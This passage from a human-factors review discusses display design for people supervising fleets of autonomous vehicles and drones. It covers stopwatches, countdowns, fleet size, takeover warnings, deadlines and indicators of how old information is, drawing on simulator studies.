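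Participants could not see how far along the passengers were. One explained that as time passed without news, it became easier to believe that the car had malfunctioned. The running stopwatch on the screen could strengthen that belief, although the same doubt might arise without it. Some participants suggested a camera inside the car or updates on the passengers' progress. A designer could also show the usual length of that type of stop beside the stopwatch, so that operators could see that 50 seconds is normal for a passenger stop.

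A fairer test would give some participants the timer, some the amber alert, some both and some neither, and scatter the difficult stops throughout each trial. It would also record how long operators took to notice a car that was really stuck, because a timer could speed up correct decisions without changing how many operators eventually made them.

### Fleet size and workload

The same experiment led to the recommendation of five vehicles per person. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, found that situation awareness was best with five cars and monitoring with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to micro-manage, and they often misjudged a stop and handed over a car that needed no help. This might be partly because an operator with three cars has plenty of time to watch each stopwatch climb.

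According to the paper's abstract, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars, the largest fleet, without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University says that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. With 24 participants, a drop could look large and still not be statistically significant, so a planner would be wise to reserve nine-car fleets for emergencies.

Coventry University reports that with about five cars, people could react quickly and stay alert without feeling overwhelmed. Participants found clear, timely messages helpful but too many of them distracting. This is a reason to be careful about adding a clock for everything that can be timed. With nine cars, a stopwatch and a countdown for each would put up to 18 changing numbers on the screen.

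These participants only had to monitor the cars, and somebody else would have dealt with the ones they reported. Each car produced a call dilemma about once every ten minutes, so a person with five cars had one roughly every two minutes. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, notes that some commercial models propose more than 30 vehicles per operator. At the same rate, 30 cars would produce a call dilemma every 20 seconds. Real cars may get into difficulty much less often than the simulated ones, which were meant to keep participants engaged. But if a fleet needs more decisions than one person can make, a clock cannot make up for that.

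### Countdowns before a driver takes over

A countdown suits a predictable handover, such as one at the end of a stretch of motorway on which a car can drive itself. Researchers have studied such handovers with drivers in simulators, mainly by measuring takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. A short takeover time does not prove that the takeover was good, because a driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic.

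*Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars* (Holländer and Pfleging, 2018) compared a countdown in seconds, a shrinking bar that showed the remaining distance, and no advance indication. Each of the 24 participants made one trip with each arrangement. The simulated car drove itself along an empty motorway for about 90 seconds while the participant sent text messages, corrected an email or watched a video. The countdown or bar appeared on the device they were using. The car then beeped and displayed a request to take over, and the participant had 10 seconds to respond before the car passed the exit.

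Participants took over after 2.78 seconds on average, and the type of indication made no significant difference to takeover time or workload. The researchers claim that an advance indication improved driving after the takeover, but their statistical test does not support this (*p* = 1). They did not measure trust.

The countdown was unlikely to improve takeover time in this experiment. Everybody heard the same loud beeps when the countdown ended, so even participants who had ignored the clock received a clear signal. All the participants took over in time, and they had little reason to hurry, because a car that got no response would have continued along the motorway. A countdown could matter more where the final signal is easy to miss, for example when it is one of several alerts in a busy control room.

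Participants' opinions of the two displays differed more than their performance with them. Eighteen participants preferred the bar and five preferred the countdown. Two participants described the countdown as "pressurizing", and four said they had ignored it because it was outside their focus of attention. Four of those who preferred the bar said they could follow it out of the corner of an eye, which would help a remote operator who is looking at another vehicle. Seven suggested adding the remaining time to the bar as a number. Holländer and Pfleging recommend this combination, though they did not test it.

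*When there is no rush to take over* (2026), a newer experiment with 32 drivers, found clearer benefits from spreading the warning over several stages. It compared a single takeover request with a sequence of information, warning and command as the car approached a motorway exit. The messages used speech, moving graphics or both. A staged warning need not include a countdown, so the results are better evidence for advance notice than for a clock.

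| Measure | Holländer and Pfleging: countdown or bar, compared with no advance indication | *When there is no rush to take over*: three stages, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | No significant difference | Shorter |
| Workload | No significant difference | Lower |
| Trust | Not measured | Higher |

The staged warnings helped most when drivers put off responding until the final command. Some people evidently use all the time they have, but the earlier messages can still prepare them. The drivers' higher trust is harder to judge because the experiment did not establish whether the car was reliable enough to justify it. A driver who learns that a final command always follows may also wait for it, and would still be waiting if it failed to come.

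Other experiments suggest that people given more notice take control later, but the delay is shorter than the extra notice. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which each extra second before a possible collision lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. At that rate, increasing the notice from 5 to 15 seconds would delay the takeover by 2 to 3 seconds and leave the driver 7 to 8 more seconds after taking control. Waiting longer is not necessarily a sign of complacency, since people may use the time to look around.

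In another simulator study, drivers had to react to a stationary vehicle ahead as soon as a countdown ended, with five seconds left before a collision. Their reactions varied less if they had first had a chance to refocus on the task. The researchers cautioned that the signal had to be noticeable.

A remote operator may need more notice than a driver, because the operator's other work is also visual. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* notes that visual side tasks lengthen takeover time, but listening tasks do not appear to. An operator studying one car's video when another car's countdown ends would be slowed in this way. Unlike a driver, who only has to look up, the operator also has to find the second car's video and work out where that car is.

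### Decisions under time pressure

A countdown may help people prepare, but a short deadline can make them rely on the machine more. *Automation reliance under time pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009) found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time to decide. This is not always over-trust. If an operator is right 90 per cent of the time when unhurried and 70 per cent when rushed, and the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the operator should defer to the aid only when rushed.

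The danger is a deadline that is shorter than necessary. If the operator in this example could have had another 20 seconds, the hurry would have lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though following the aid was the best response to the short deadline. A measure of trust would not reveal this loss, because the operator would only seem to agree with the machine a little more often than usual.

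In experiments on simulated automated driving, people who had more than about 3.5 seconds to decide made close to rational choices, while those with less time chose more intuitively. That threshold applies to particular driving tasks. An operator who must read a message, check a map and look at a video will need much longer, as the 13-second average at Coventry suggests.

Time pressure does not always make people passive. Even with shorter veto windows, participants in Ruff and colleagues' drone simulation acted before the computer could.

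The effect of a deadline should also be separated from the effect of the clock that displays it, because a shorter deadline changes what a person can do, whereas a countdown only tells them how much time is left. Holländer and Pfleging's participants had 10 seconds to take over whether or not they had seen a countdown, and their workload ratings hardly differed, although two of them felt pressed by the numbers. An experiment on veto windows could keep the limit at 30 seconds and hide the countdown from half of the participants. If those who could see it accepted more wrong actions, the countdown would be the cause. If both groups accepted equally many, the designer should look at the limit instead.

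### Timelines for several aircraft

A timeline places all the vehicles' tasks on the same scale, which shows how their demands will overlap in a way that a separate clock for each vehicle does not. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several US Air Force experiments with such displays.

Some studies were small tests of layout, in which participants only had to read information from the display. They were equally fast and accurate with horizontal and vertical timelines, though most preferred the horizontal one. In another test, either the timeline slid past a fixed marker for the present, or the marker moved along a fixed timeline. Participants did best with the sliding timeline at the faster of two speeds, especially on questions about planning. The apparent flow may have made it easier to judge how soon one event would follow another.

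The researchers then built a timeline into a simulator for four aircraft on surveillance missions. Each aircraft had a coloured horizontal bar with symbols for its tasks and condition, and the missions appeared above the bars. Operators could assign a mission by dragging it to an aircraft's bar, or use the same window to send an aircraft back to refuel. Participants did trials with and without the timeline.

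Participants performed better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, significantly so on eight. Because the improvement extended to secondary tasks in other windows, Ruff and Calhoun think the timeline reduced overall workload and left people with more attention to spare. This inference is reasonable, but people could also have performed better by working harder.

A larger doubt is that the comparison did not separate the timeline's information about time from its easier controls. Without the timeline, participants had to carry out the same steps through several windows, mainly by selecting symbols on the map. Testing a timeline that participants could read but not operate could have shown which mattered. The missions were also fairly simple, with one aircraft on each and few deadlines.

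A timeline can also make people too concerned with the future, as the MIT schedule panel did by highlighting distant clashes. The Air Force team's next design gave operators more help in judging urgency. It arranged the timeline by target instead of by aircraft, because several aircraft had to work on each target before a deadline. The simplest version showed the deadline for the whole task and the time at which the latest picture of the target would expire. A second version added coloured zones with recommended deadlines for each step, and a third also highlighted the aircraft that the software recommended. The researchers had begun to study these displays but had no results when they reported. The third version would need particular care because it combines a recommendation with a deadline, and people in a hurry are more likely to accept a recommendation.

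### Showing how old the information is

Remote operators often see video that looks live but shows a place as it was some time ago. A time limit on the picture's age addresses this problem. The data link causes part of the delay, usually well under a second. The total delay can be much longer when one vehicle scouts ahead for another.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied a drone that flew ahead of a ground robot carrying supplies. The drone's camera showed what the robot would meet later. If the drone is 200 metres ahead and the robot travels at 2 metres per second, the drone's original picture of a spot is 100 seconds old when the robot gets there. A log might have fallen or a parked truck might have left in that time, and then the drone's picture and the robot's sensors would disagree.

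The 33 participants watched simulated missions on video. The experiment varied whether the robot asked the operator to make takeover decisions and whether the drone's information conflicted with the robot's. Conflicting information made participants more likely to take over but did not significantly increase how long they took to decide. Participants valued the drone's view for its overview and the sense of safety, even though this view conflicted with the robot's sensors half of the time. Requests from the robot made them feel more responsible without increasing their reported workload.

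The thesis recommends a way to replay what the drone saw and a "time-delta indicator", which shows the time difference between the drone's information and the robot's. The indicator is an elapsed-time display for information instead of for a vehicle's condition. The experiment did not compare people with and without the indicator, so its effect on trust and decisions is unknown.

The US Army's convoy experiment gives a reason for caution, because telling participants the age of the information undid most of the benefit of giving them reasons. An age is difficult to use without some idea of how quickly the scene changes. If changes happen at random, once every *u* seconds on average, the probability that a picture *a* seconds old is out of date is:

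*P*(out of date) = 1 − *e*^(−*a*/*u*)

On a busy road where something changes every ten minutes on average, a picture that is 100 seconds old has a 15 per cent chance of being out of date. On a forest track where something changes once a day, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. An operator who saw only "100 seconds" on both screens might trust the forest picture too little or the road picture too much.

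A designer could make the indicator change colour sooner on the busy road than on the forest track. But the software would have to estimate how fast each scene changes, and it could be wrong, so the colour would be another recommendation for the operator to check. The Coventry participants left alone some amber-bordered cars that the researchers had expected them to report.
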